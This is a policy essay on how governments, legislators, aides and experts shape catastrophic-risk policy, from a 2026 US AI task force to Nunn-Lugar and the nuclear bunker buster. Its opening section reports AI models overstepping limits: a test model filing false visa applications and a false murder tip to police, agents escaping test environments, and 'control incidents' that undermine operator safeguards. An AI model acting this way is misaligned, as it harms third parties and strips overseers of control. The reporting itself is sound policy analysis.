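In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where several signed a one-page accord with no penalties or timetable. The signatories were Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure".

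On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had told agencies to call "super intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and personnel director Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan notes that the Force had no budget and no authority from Congress. But its leaders have legal powers in their own jobs, and those may matter more than the Force's charter.

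Five days later Anthropic told the Force about several incidents. A model it was testing had submitted 20 false visa applications through a real State Department website, and another false submission, a tip about a murder, had gone to Philadelphia police. The Force's leaders responded that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) observed that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that did not report. They also cited no statute. Trump was now demanding incident reports without using the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his own reporting requirement.

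The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027. By then it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees: Michael's on incident reporting, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work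 with a 120-day clock*.

So far the Force has publicly produced a reporting demand, a charter and plans for studies. The most useful document of that week came from existing agencies. On 16 October the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so undermines its operator's safeguards. Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The guidance puts attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent in a separate category.

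Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the cause of each incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The guidance also sets up channels for reporting near misses.

However, companies may hesitate to use these channels because, as Hoefer warns, plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a frank report to show what a company knew and when. The Force makes this worse by handling both reporting and enforcement. Ferguson leads its enforcement committee, and his agency is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. In American aviation, pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The Force could copy part of this system by having a testing agency receive the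 reports, but Congress would probably have to act to protect companies from private lawsuits.

### Britain's institute without a statute

In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government showed how quickly a prime minister can set up a new institution. It announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science department, so ministers could create it under their general powers and needed Parliament only to approve the department's money. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later.

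The institute hired experienced researchers and began testing models while the EU was still negotiating its law. But without a statute it cannot require a company to provide a model, answer questions or delay a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not given the institute access to their models before release, despite promises made at a summit the previous autumn. Access later improved, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The companies could still withdraw, so the institute has a reason not to offend them.

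Ministers can also change the institute's work without asking Parliament. When they renamed it, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Starmer's government had said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. A statute could give the institute a right of access, and a minister who wanted to close it would have to explain why to Parliament. It would not guarantee good staff or enough money, as the empty pandemic office in Washington shows.

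### Speed and unchecked power

Executive action suits testing programmes and other measures that a government may need to revise as it learns, but it is less suitable for reporting duties that are useful only if companies expect them to last. Executive power is most dangerous where an official can use it alone and nobody can undo the result. For example, a president who could force AI companies to remove their safeguards in an emergency might use the models to watch opponents and stay in office. Congress might have to override a veto to end the emergency.

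British law deals with this problem by letting ministers act first and making them seek Parliament's approval soon afterwards. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can issue broad emergency regulations at once. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can issue new ones. A government with a large majority would usually win the vote, which weakens the check, but ministers still have to defend their decision during the emergency.

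Members of Congress from both parties have supported a similar rule, under which a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Congress could apply the same rule to AI, letting a president halt a dangerous release immediately but requiring Congress to vote to continue the halt. Approval after the fact cannot work for a nuclear first strike, so any check on that decision has to come before the order.

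## What individual legislators can change

Unlike a president, who can give some orders alone, a legislator almost always needs other people's votes. But a few positions greatly reduce how many colleagues a legislator has to persuade.

### Positions with unusual power

Committee chairs and party leaders can stall a bill by not scheduling it. The chairs of the appropriations subcommittees can do more, because each one oversees the first draft of a must-pass spending bill. A subcommittee chair can end a programme by leaving out its money, and anyone who wants to restore it then has to win a vote. The three sponsors of the 1992 amendment that halted nuclear tests included the Senate majority leader and the senior Republican appropriator.

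A close vote can give one member as much power as a committee chair, though that power disappears as soon as the majority grows. In 2022 the US Senate was split 50–50, and the Democrats needed all fifty of their senators to pass a law that put roughly $370 billion into energy and climate programmes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia was the most willing of them to vote no, so he decided much of what the law contained.

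Ordinary members can propose amendments, question officials and publicize the answers, though House leaders usually decide which amendments reach the floor. Senators can obstruct more easily, because the Senate does its routine business by unanimous consent. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville alone delayed more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion policy, but the Pentagon kept the policy. Withholding consent lets one senator block a lot, but it is a poor way to get anything adopted. Sponsors of the current AI bills still need leaders to schedule a vote.

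### Nunn, Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held Mikhail Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup. The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four of its republics, and nobody knew who would control them if it broke up. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and left doubting that he had kept control of the weapons throughout the coup.

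Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, proposed letting the president spend $1 billion of the defence budget on help for the Soviet Union, including food and medicine. They put the plan in the final text of the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had voted on it, because both had passed their versions of the bill before the coup. The economy was weak, and on 5 November a Democrat won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on health care and jobs. Many members took the result as a warning against foreign aid. President George H. W. Bush did not back the plan, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it about a week after the election.

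The Senate approved a new version before the end of the month. Nunn's partner this time was Richard Lugar, a Republican and former chair of the Foreign Relations Committee. They halved the sum and concentrated it on securing and destroying weapons, so colleagues could defend the spending as protection for Americans. They could also base a detailed case on a study that Harvard researchers had just finished of what might happen to the arsenal. They invited members of both parties to a breakfast briefing on 21 November, then attached the measure to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. On 25 November, more than 80 senators voted for it and fewer than ten against. The final law allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $400 million from its other programmes. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

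The result was the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar. The last totals for its work in the former Soviet Union come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013):

| | Number at the start | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
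| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |

A deactivated warhead is one that has been removed from its missile or bomber, and Russia did not let Americans watch it dismantle warheads. Other work probably did more to reduce the danger of theft. The programme paid for 616 train shipments of warheads to safer storage or dismantlement, and improved security at 24 storage sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the programme also found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

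These results took many years. The Pentagon had to take the first $400 million from programmes it already wanted, and it initially spent very little. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* complained that the programme had become a bureaucracy and had "done relatively little". That criticism was reasonable for the early years, but much less so given the later totals. Work inside Russia shrank after 2012, when Moscow refused to renew the main agreement, and the two countries suspended their cooperation there after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

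### What would have happened without them

The two senators deserve only part of the credit for what the table lists. Moscow had agreed in the START treaty of July 1991 to make large cuts, and would have retired many ageing missiles at its own expense. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons on their territory for several reasons, including security assurances, compensation and pressure from Washington and Moscow. American money made the cuts faster and safer, and gave American negotiators something to offer.

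Someone else might also have proposed the programme. Aspin had wanted to spend defence money on the Soviet Union from the start, and Secretary of State James Baker promised to use the new funds as soon as Congress had provided them. Without Nunn and Lugar, the government would plausibly have started something similar a year or so later, with less money. In that case, they contributed the extra safety in that year, plus whatever the larger budget bought afterwards. That contribution could still be very large, because the weapons were probably hardest to control in the months after the Soviet collapse.

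Lugar seems to have been harder to replace than Nunn at the critical moment. Nunn already had seniority, the committee and alarming news from Moscow when the first attempt failed, and Aspin was another powerful Democrat. Lugar, a respected Republican, gave members of the president's party a reason to support a plan the president had not requested. The smaller sum and narrower purpose must have helped too, but everything changed within the same two weeks, so nobody can separate the effects with much confidence.

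The political scientist John Kingdon developed a widely used account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with officials and others involved in American health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three streams that develop largely independently:

- **Problems:** conditions that officials have come to believe they should do something about.
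- **Policies:** proposals that specialists have been working on, often for years and sometimes for a different problem.
- **Politics:** the public mood, election results, and who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can bring together a problem, a proposal and political support. Kingdon calls people who do this policy entrepreneurs. In 1991 the Soviet coup attempt created the problem and the Harvard study provided a detailed proposal, but the measure lacked political support until Nunn and Lugar rewrote it. They also had a deadline, because Congress was about to adjourn for the year.

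Kingdon's idea of a policy window is more useful for preparing than for predicting. After a law passes, it's always possible to find a window that was open, but Kingdon gives no test that Nunn could have used in early November to tell whether he had one. A member should have a proposal ready before the crisis, since nobody could have produced a serious plan for the Soviet arsenal from scratch in two weeks. Some windows open on a schedule, such as those created by the annual spending bills.

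### Hobson and the nuclear bunker buster

David Hobson, an Ohio Republican, used one of those scheduled opportunities. In early 2003 he became chair of the House subcommittee that funds energy and water programmes, which include nuclear warheads. Mother Jones' *Failure to Launch* describes him as a former businessman with four military bases in his district who admitted he knew little about nuclear weapons.

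George W. Bush's administration wanted to study a nuclear bomb called the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. It would burrow a few metres into rock before exploding, which would send much more of its energy into an underground bunker. The United States already had one earth-penetrating nuclear bomb, the B61-11, but some ground was too hard for it. Supporters thought the new weapon would deter countries that hid leaders or weapons factories underground. Critics thought it would make a president readier to use nuclear weapons and give other countries a reason to build their own.

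Congress had ordered a National Academy of Sciences report on the technical questions. The report, published in April 2005, had findings that supported each side. It found that a bomb exploded underground could destroy a bunker with 15 to 25 times less explosive power than one exploded on the surface, which would reduce civilian casualties in a city by a factor of 2 to 10. But no bomb could go deep enough to contain the blast and fallout, and an attack near a city could still cause more than a million casualties.

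The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* traces the project's funding by year. For 2004 the administration requested $15 million, and Congress gave it $7.5 million and forbade engineering development without specific approval. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had called the project a study, "nothing more and nothing less". Then the administration requested $27.6 million for 2005 and included a five-year plan costing $484.7 million, enough to take the weapon well beyond a study. The agency in charge said the later figures were only placeholders in case the president and Congress decided to go ahead.

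Ellen Tauscher, a Democrat in the House minority, challenged the agency over the plan in a letter and led an amendment to the defence authorization that would have moved the money to conventional weapons. The House rejected it by 214 votes to 204 on 20 May 2004. On 15 June the Senate rejected a similar attempt by 55 to 42. Between those two votes, Hobson's subcommittee approved a spending bill with no money for the bunker buster.

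Supporters of the weapon now needed a majority to put the money back, whereas Tauscher had earlier needed one to take it out. Nobody in the House tried to restore it, and the House passed Hobson's bill by 370 votes to 16. The earlier votes in favour of the weapon no longer helped it, because they had only authorized the spending.

Hobson still had to negotiate with the Senate, where Pete Domenici, the New Mexico Republican who chaired the equivalent subcommittee, supported the bunker buster. The Senate's bill was stuck in a dispute over storing nuclear waste in Nevada, so the two men bargained over a combined spending law at the end of the year. Domenici accepted the cut in exchange for more money for the nuclear laboratories in his state, and he acknowledged the trade to a reporter.

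Rumsfeld tried again in March 2005, telling Hobson over breakfast at the Pentagon that he intended to get the weapon. Hobson replied that he knew how to count votes and would beat him. The administration had cut its request for 2006 to $4 million for the Energy Department and $4.5 million for the Air Force. Hobson's subcommittee again refused the Energy Department's share, while the Senate voted to provide it. In October Domenici announced that the administration had dropped the request. The American Institute of Physics's *No Nuclear “Bunker Buster” Money in FY 2006 DOE Funding Bill* (2005) reported that research would now concentrate on conventional weapons. The Pentagon got $4 million for a non-nuclear test, and the administration requested no money for the nuclear version in 2007.

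Hobson did not kill the bunker buster alone, although Government Executive's *Forward Observer* (2006) wrote that he did so "single-handedly". Tauscher and her allies had come within six switched votes of winning without him, and Domenici could have held out for the money. History News Network gives much of the credit to campaign groups such as the Council for a Livable World. President Bush also did not fight very hard for the weapon. Hobson told Mother Jones that "nobody called", although Bush knew him well enough to confront him in person if he was worried.

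Even so, Hobson probably decided what happened in those two years. Both chambers had just voted to keep the programme in the authorization bill, so a more typical Republican chair would very likely have funded it. His position as chair made the difference, and his reputation helped. By his own account he told Rumsfeld "I'm more of a hawk than you", and a member without his record of supporting the military would have found it harder to oppose a weapon in wartime. He also had Democratic allies and a ready alternative, the conventional weapon. Seniority in the field mattered less, since he had chaired the subcommittee for little more than a year.

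The long-run effect is much less certain. On the original schedule, the study would have finished in late 2006, and Congress would then have had to approve engineering development. By January 2007 the Democrats controlled both chambers. That May the same House subcommittee, under a Democratic chair, refused all funding for a less provocative warhead programme. Congress might well have ended the bunker buster project then even without Hobson. If so, he prevented only the completion of the study and any harm it might have done to efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

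That less provocative programme, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, was Hobson's own idea. One sentence in a conference report was enough to start it, with $9 million he had taken from research on other new weapons. It was meant to make warheads more dependable without testing them or giving them new abilities, and Hobson hoped it would let the government scrap thousands of spares. But he could not control how officials interpreted it. According to Mother Jones, the laboratories and the administration treated it as permission for several generations of new weapons.

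Hobson's victory lasted about twenty years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Funds Nuclear Bunker-Buster Prototype* reports that Congress has now funded work on a new air-delivered weapon for the same kind of target. In November 2026 a draft Senate spending bill added $77.1 million for a bomb called the B94. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks this could be the same weapon, but officials have not confirmed it. A chair who removes money from one year's bill has to keep it out of every later bill too, and he left Congress in 2009.

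### Lord Bird's future generations bill

Some capable legislators fail even with a ready proposal and friends in every party. In October 2019 John Bird, co-founder of the magazine *The Big Issue* and a member of Britain's House of Lords who belongs to no party, introduced a bill to make public bodies consider people not yet born, modelled on a 2015 Welsh law. His May 2021 version would have set national wellbeing goals, required public bodies to assess their effects on future generations, and created a commission and a parliamentary committee to watch over them.

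Thirty-six members spoke at the main Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021), and nearly all of them welcomed the bill's aim. Nobody proposed an amendment, and the Lords passed it on 4 February 2022. It went to the House of Commons four days later with a Conservative sponsor, Simon Fell, but lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that spring. Bird reintroduced it in July 2022, and UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* records no further progress.

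The government had said from the start that it would not support the bill. Lord True, the minister who answered for the government, argued that existing rules already made officials consider the long term, that it was hard to see how courts could enforce such duties, and that commissioners serving for seven years might impose one view of the future. He also thought a commission could let departments avoid responsibility for long-term thinking by doing it for them. The objection about enforcement has some merit, since Lord Thomas, a supporter and former senior judge, said the duties in the Welsh law might be too vague to enforce, though he believed Bird's version had fixed this.

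In Kingdon's terms, Bird had a policy but not the politics. Without ministers' support, his bill had to compete with other members' bills for a few Fridays a year in the Commons. Members of the Lords have no budget to offer in exchange for that time, so Bird could not make a trade like Hobson's with Domenici. His bill also did not address one urgent danger. When a newly elected MP asked what it would do for a constituent in trouble, Bird answered "Nothing", and said it might have helped if Parliament had passed it decades earlier. Nunn and Lugar asked for a limited sum to deal with weapons that frightened their colleagues that month, while Bird asked every minister to accept permanent outside supervision.

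It isn't clear how much Bird's bill would have reduced catastrophic risk, since it was mostly about poverty, health and the environment. But even failed bills can be useful. Kingdon found that proposals often circulate for years before they pass, and that repeated hearings and speeches get people used to them, which he called softening up. Bird's debates may have had some of this effect, though there is no sign yet that they changed any decision.

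### Scoring legislators

Case studies favour the legislators people remember. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman have tried to measure every member of the US Congress since 1973 in the same way, with a Legislative Effectiveness Score. *Methodology*, from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which they run, explains how the score works.

The score follows every bill a member sponsors through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the member's own chamber, and becoming law. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a post office, counts 1 point. An ordinary substantive bill counts 5, and one that gets significant press coverage counts 10. The three types of bill at five stages make fifteen indicators. At each stage, the researchers divide the member's points by the points of all members in the chamber. With N members, the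 score is:

score = (N / 5) × (sum of the member's shares at the five stages)

The average score is always 1. Suppose a representative has 1% of the House's points at each of the first four stages and 2% of the points for bills that became law. The shares add up to 0.06, and 435 / 5 × 0.06 gives a score of about 5.2. Far fewer bills become law than members introduce, so one law raises the score much more than one introduction.

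Legislators differ widely in legislative effectiveness. Vanderbilt University's *Legislative effectiveness research is joint initiative between Vanderbilt, University of Virginia* (2023) reports that Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, had the highest score in the House for 2021 and 2022, more than seven times the average. Committee chairs, majority-party members and long-serving members score higher than others, so the centre that produces the scores also calculates a benchmark for each member based on seniority, party status and any committee or subcommittee chair. It rates members as above expectations if they score more than one and a half times their benchmark, and below expectations if they score less than half of it.

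Holding a chair may not cause the success, since parties may promote people who were already good at passing bills. Volden and Wiseman's research also associates success with habits that any member can adopt, such as specializing in subjects they know from an earlier career and looking for allies outside their usual group. Nunn and Lugar fit that description well. *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2024) extended the scores to 97 state chambers, which is useful now that states are writing their own AI laws.

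The score leaves out much of what matters to a study of catastrophic risk. The original method ignored provisions that passed inside someone else's bill. Nunn and Lugar's measure became law as part of a House bill, so it would have earned neither senator any points for a new law. Since 2021 the centre has used software to compare texts, and it credits the sponsor when a large part of a bill appears in another law. But a rider that a member never introduced as a separate bill still earns no credit, and a sponsor whose text changes substantially in negotiation may lose credit. The new House scores correlate with the old ones at about 0.9.

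The score also cannot measure harm that a member prevents, or distinguish laws that lower a risk from laws that raise one. Hobson sponsored the energy and water bill for 2006, which became law, and he would have earned the same points if it had funded the bunker buster. A member who wanted a high score would do better to pass several minor bills than to spend two years stopping a weapon.

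## What legislative staff and outside experts can change

David Hobson knew little about nuclear weapons when he became chair of the subcommittee that funded them. This is normal in Congress, where members vote on far more subjects than anyone could study, so they rely on their aides and on outsiders the aides trust.

### From first memo to final text

A member of the House of Representatives can hire up to 18 full-time aides. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji 2025) reports that about a quarter of these aides work on legislation at any given time. The average aide earns just under $45,000 a year and leaves Congress after a little more than two years.

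Suppose an aide to a House member thinks every laboratory should have to report accidents with dangerous germs. The aide writes the member a short memo on the problem, the likely cost and who would object. If the member agrees, the aide asks the Congressional Research Service, which answers such questions in confidence, what the law already requires. The aide also calls agencies, universities and companies. Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel then turn the proposal into legal language. They work for both parties and do not give policy advice, but their questions often reveal choices that nobody has made, such as whether a hospital counts as a laboratory.

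If a committee chair takes up the bill, the committee's staff take over. They are usually more experienced and specialize in the committee's subjects. They suggest witnesses, write questions for members to ask, and often rewrite the bill before the committee votes. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the bill's cost, and a high estimate can force them to scale the bill back. Committee staff also help decide what the Government Accountability Office will audit, which affects the evidence Congress will have a year or two later.

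In the final negotiations, senior aides from both parties and both chambers go through the text together and refer only the hardest disputes to their members. Aides have the most discretion over details on which the members have no firm opinion, such as whether an agency "shall" or "may" act, how the law defines a term, and whether a duty has a deadline. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act lost the deadline for its emergency strategy in a committee rewrite, and an alert aide could have objected. An aide who keeps going beyond what the member wants will soon lose the member's trust.

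Aides also influence which problems a member hears about. *Congressional staffing*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to take such jobs, gives the example of Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman. While visiting the Centers for Disease Control in 1981, he met a scientist who had noticed a deadly pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. Westmoreland organized the first congressional hearing on AIDS in April 1982, when doctors knew of about 200 cases. Despite this early warning, Congress did not pass its main law on care for people with HIV until eight years later.

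### Measuring the influence of staff

Aides don't sign the bills they write, so researchers infer their influence from what happens when aides change jobs. Kao and Ji followed about 2,800 House aides who moved between offices from 2016 to 2022. If the new office then produces more bills and the old one fewer, the aide was probably productive. By this method, staff account for 49% of the difference in bills between offices with above-average and below-average output. Their share falls to 20–25% for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, where committee staff and party leaders matter more. It is about 40% for bills that become law.

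These figures describe whole teams and cannot be divided to give one aide's share. They also include the effect of anything that follows an aide from office to office, such as a lobbyist who offers draft bills. Kao and Ji found that aides within an office can largely substitute for one another, which suggests that an office that loses one good aide can often make up the lost output with another.

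In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) tested whether members who had employed the same aide became more alike. They used records from 1997 to 2010 and controlled for seniority, committee posts and similar factors. Members who shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, had slightly closer Legislative Effectiveness Scores than expected. The average member scores one point, and a one-point rise in the scores of a member's linked colleagues was associated with a 0.043-point rise in the member's own. Voting records were also slightly more alike (0.028), but only when the analysis included less senior policy aides.

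Members may simply hire from offices that already resemble their own. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at shared junior staff who had no role in policy and found no effect, which is what we would expect if policy aides were the cause. They also looked at pairs of offices that would share a senior aide only later. That estimate, 0.027, was not reliably different from either zero or the main result, so they advise some caution about cause and effect. In state legislatures, members who share aides do not consistently vote alike.

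Both studies measure the quantity of ordinary legislation or how members vote, so neither can show whether an aide made a law safer. An aide may well have more influence over an obscure clause on pathogens than over a vote on taxes, because the member is less likely to have a settled view on the clause. But few of the member's colleagues will care about it either, and the committee chair can still ignore it.

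### Does expert information change decisions?

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in an American state legislature. A staff member of the legislature's veterans caucus offered 76 legislators private briefings on four bills each, chosen at random from sixteen. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they were assigned a briefing and 8.1% of the others. The effect was concentrated among legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. About 76% of the legislators assigned that briefing voted for the bill, compared with about 93% of the others. This suggests that briefings may help stop bad provisions, but the evidence comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards.

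*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a repeat the next year, with less clear results. Either a caucus staffer or a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue gave legislators the same information. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised support by an estimated 4 percentage points, but the standard error was 3.1, so chance could explain the whole increase. In three further experiments in another state, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding and sent some of them research by email or post. Almost none tweeted, whether or not they had received the research.

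Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators may trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. That is plausible, but the difference between the two messengers could also be due to chance. They also point out that their lobbyists arrived after the bills were largely written, and that lobbying may work better on the few people who draft a bill or control its progress. Ordinary voters can have more effect at that late stage. In a randomized trial in Michigan, contact from constituents raised state legislators' support for a bill by about 12 percentage points.

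The strongest evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited a random half of them to a 45-minute session on trials showing that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending the session had raised the chance that a town used such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so each invitation raised the chance by about 4 points.

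It is unusually easy to convince officials to send reminder letters, because the letters are cheap, a mayor can adopt them without persuading a legislature, and researchers can measure the results within months. Nobody can run a trial of preventing a pandemic that comes once a century. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to study.

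Experts on catastrophic risk can still test some of the steps that might lead to a disaster. Kevin Esvelt's team showed that most DNA suppliers would ship disguised fragments of a deadly virus, and a legislator could understand that result without estimating the probability of a pandemic. That kind of evidence probably carries over best from these experiments.

### Who gets a meeting

An expert first has to reach someone with influence. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes how the group randomly varied a few words in the emails, calling the people who wanted to attend, all of whom were donors, either "concerned constituents" or "active political donors".

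The offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff to 2.4% of the groups described as constituents and 12.5% of those described as donors. That is about 3 offices out of 127 against 8 out of 64, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, though a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Groups described as donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting with anyone (48% against 43%). Being described as donors seems to have mainly affected how senior an official they met.

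The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine of the members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. Access may matter more for catastrophic risk than it did for that bill, which sought as many cosponsors as possible, because one chair or chief of staff can decide whether a small provision goes into a large bill. Future generations are among those who would benefit most from such a provision, but they cannot donate or ask for a meeting.

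### An estimate of one aide's influence

80,000 Hours interviewed government employees who told it that individual aides on appropriations committees had raised or lowered an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. It concludes that an aide on the right committee may do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes. The guide draws on conversations with only four people, who would naturally remember the successes, and it gives no figure for the chance that someone else would have made the same change. A fuller estimate has three parts:

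money moved = money in play × share due to one aide × chance that nobody else would have done it

The numbers in the table are illustrative guesses. The low case is a junior aide who drafts a funding request, and the high case is a senior appropriations aide with an idea that no one else is promoting.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in play in a year | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |
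| Share due to one aide | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Money moved | $25,000 | $6 million | $175 million |

The high estimate is 7,000 times the low one, although none of the individual guesses is absurd. The middle estimate reduces the aide's $100 million to $6 million. That is less than the $10 million to $20 million a year that 80,000 Hours thinks a foundation's programme officer can influence, though that figure needs the same discount.

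Moving money also does good only if the new use is better than the old one. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, each dollar spent on their package of preventive measures is worth about $1.60 to Americans, so $6 million would be worth roughly $10 million. On their best guesses, it would be worth about $120 million. But an appropriations subcommittee divides a fixed total, so the money has to come from another programme, which may also be useful. If an aide moves it to something less useful, the move does net harm.

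The same method applies to a clause in a law. Suppose a provision would cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $6.5 billion on the cautious assumptions. If an aide raises its chance of passing by one percentage point, and there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have done so, the aide's work has an expected value of about $20 million. That is a large return on one salary, but it depends on the provision working, and nobody can verify a reduction that small.

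These estimates can therefore help people choose between jobs, but they are not much use for deciding how many aides the world needs. The largest gains come from working where a lot of money or legal text is undecided, on a subject that no one else would cover. An aide who works hard on an issue that many others already cover can still change almost nothing.

### Britain's All-Party Group for Future Generations

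An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of members of both Houses of the UK Parliament who share an interest. Parliament gives these groups no staff, so outsiders often run them. The APPG for Future Generations started in 2017 to counter short-term thinking in politics. The *APPG on Future Generations impact report* describes a first period in which the group spent £38,000, employed roughly one person and held 11 events. The group's membership grew from 23 in March 2019 to 75. It also campaigned for Lord Bird's future generations bill and for a parliamentary committee on risk.

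The *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* covers the next 13 months, when the group spent £63,500 on the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. It says the group met 59% of its targets and achieved one "key policy win" for about every £35,000 spent, and that "this impact can be attributed to the APPG". It also claims that local authorities had taken up the group's ideas, as had the government in its work on resilience.

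The group's strongest claim concerns the House of Lords committee on risk planning, which the Lords set up after the group had asked for one. The committee criticized Britain's risk register in 2021, and ministers changed how the register worked in 2023. But the Lords might have set up the committee anyway, because they chose the subject during the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost anyone could see that Britain had prepared badly. Other reviewers were also pressing for changes to the register. If there was a 20% chance that the Lords would not have set up the committee without the group, and the committee deserves a quarter of the credit for the changes, the group's share is 5%. That might be good value for about £100,000, though both percentages are guesses.

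The claim about Bird's bill is weaker. The group counted two bills and hundreds of media articles as progress, but Parliament passed neither bill.

Sam, who ran the group's secretariat from 2019 to 2021, wrote both impact reports. An employee has a reason to judge their employer's success generously, although admitting that the group missed 41% of its targets suggests some candour. Better evidence would come from the people the group tried to influence, such as members of the Lords explaining why they chose that subject, or officials explaining what prompted a change to the register.

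### Privately funded fellows

Wealthy donors who worry about existential risk paid for much of this work. According to the EA Forum's page *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, by June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. In the United States, similar donors have paid for people to work inside Congress.

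The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices as fellows since 1973, usually for a year. Offices welcome fellows because they bring expertise the offices could not otherwise afford. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for congressional committees and federal agencies that were developing AI policy.

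Critics said the fellows would direct Congress towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also pointed to the foundation's links with leading AI companies, including Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, and warned that licensing rules justified by existential risk could protect those companies from smaller competitors.

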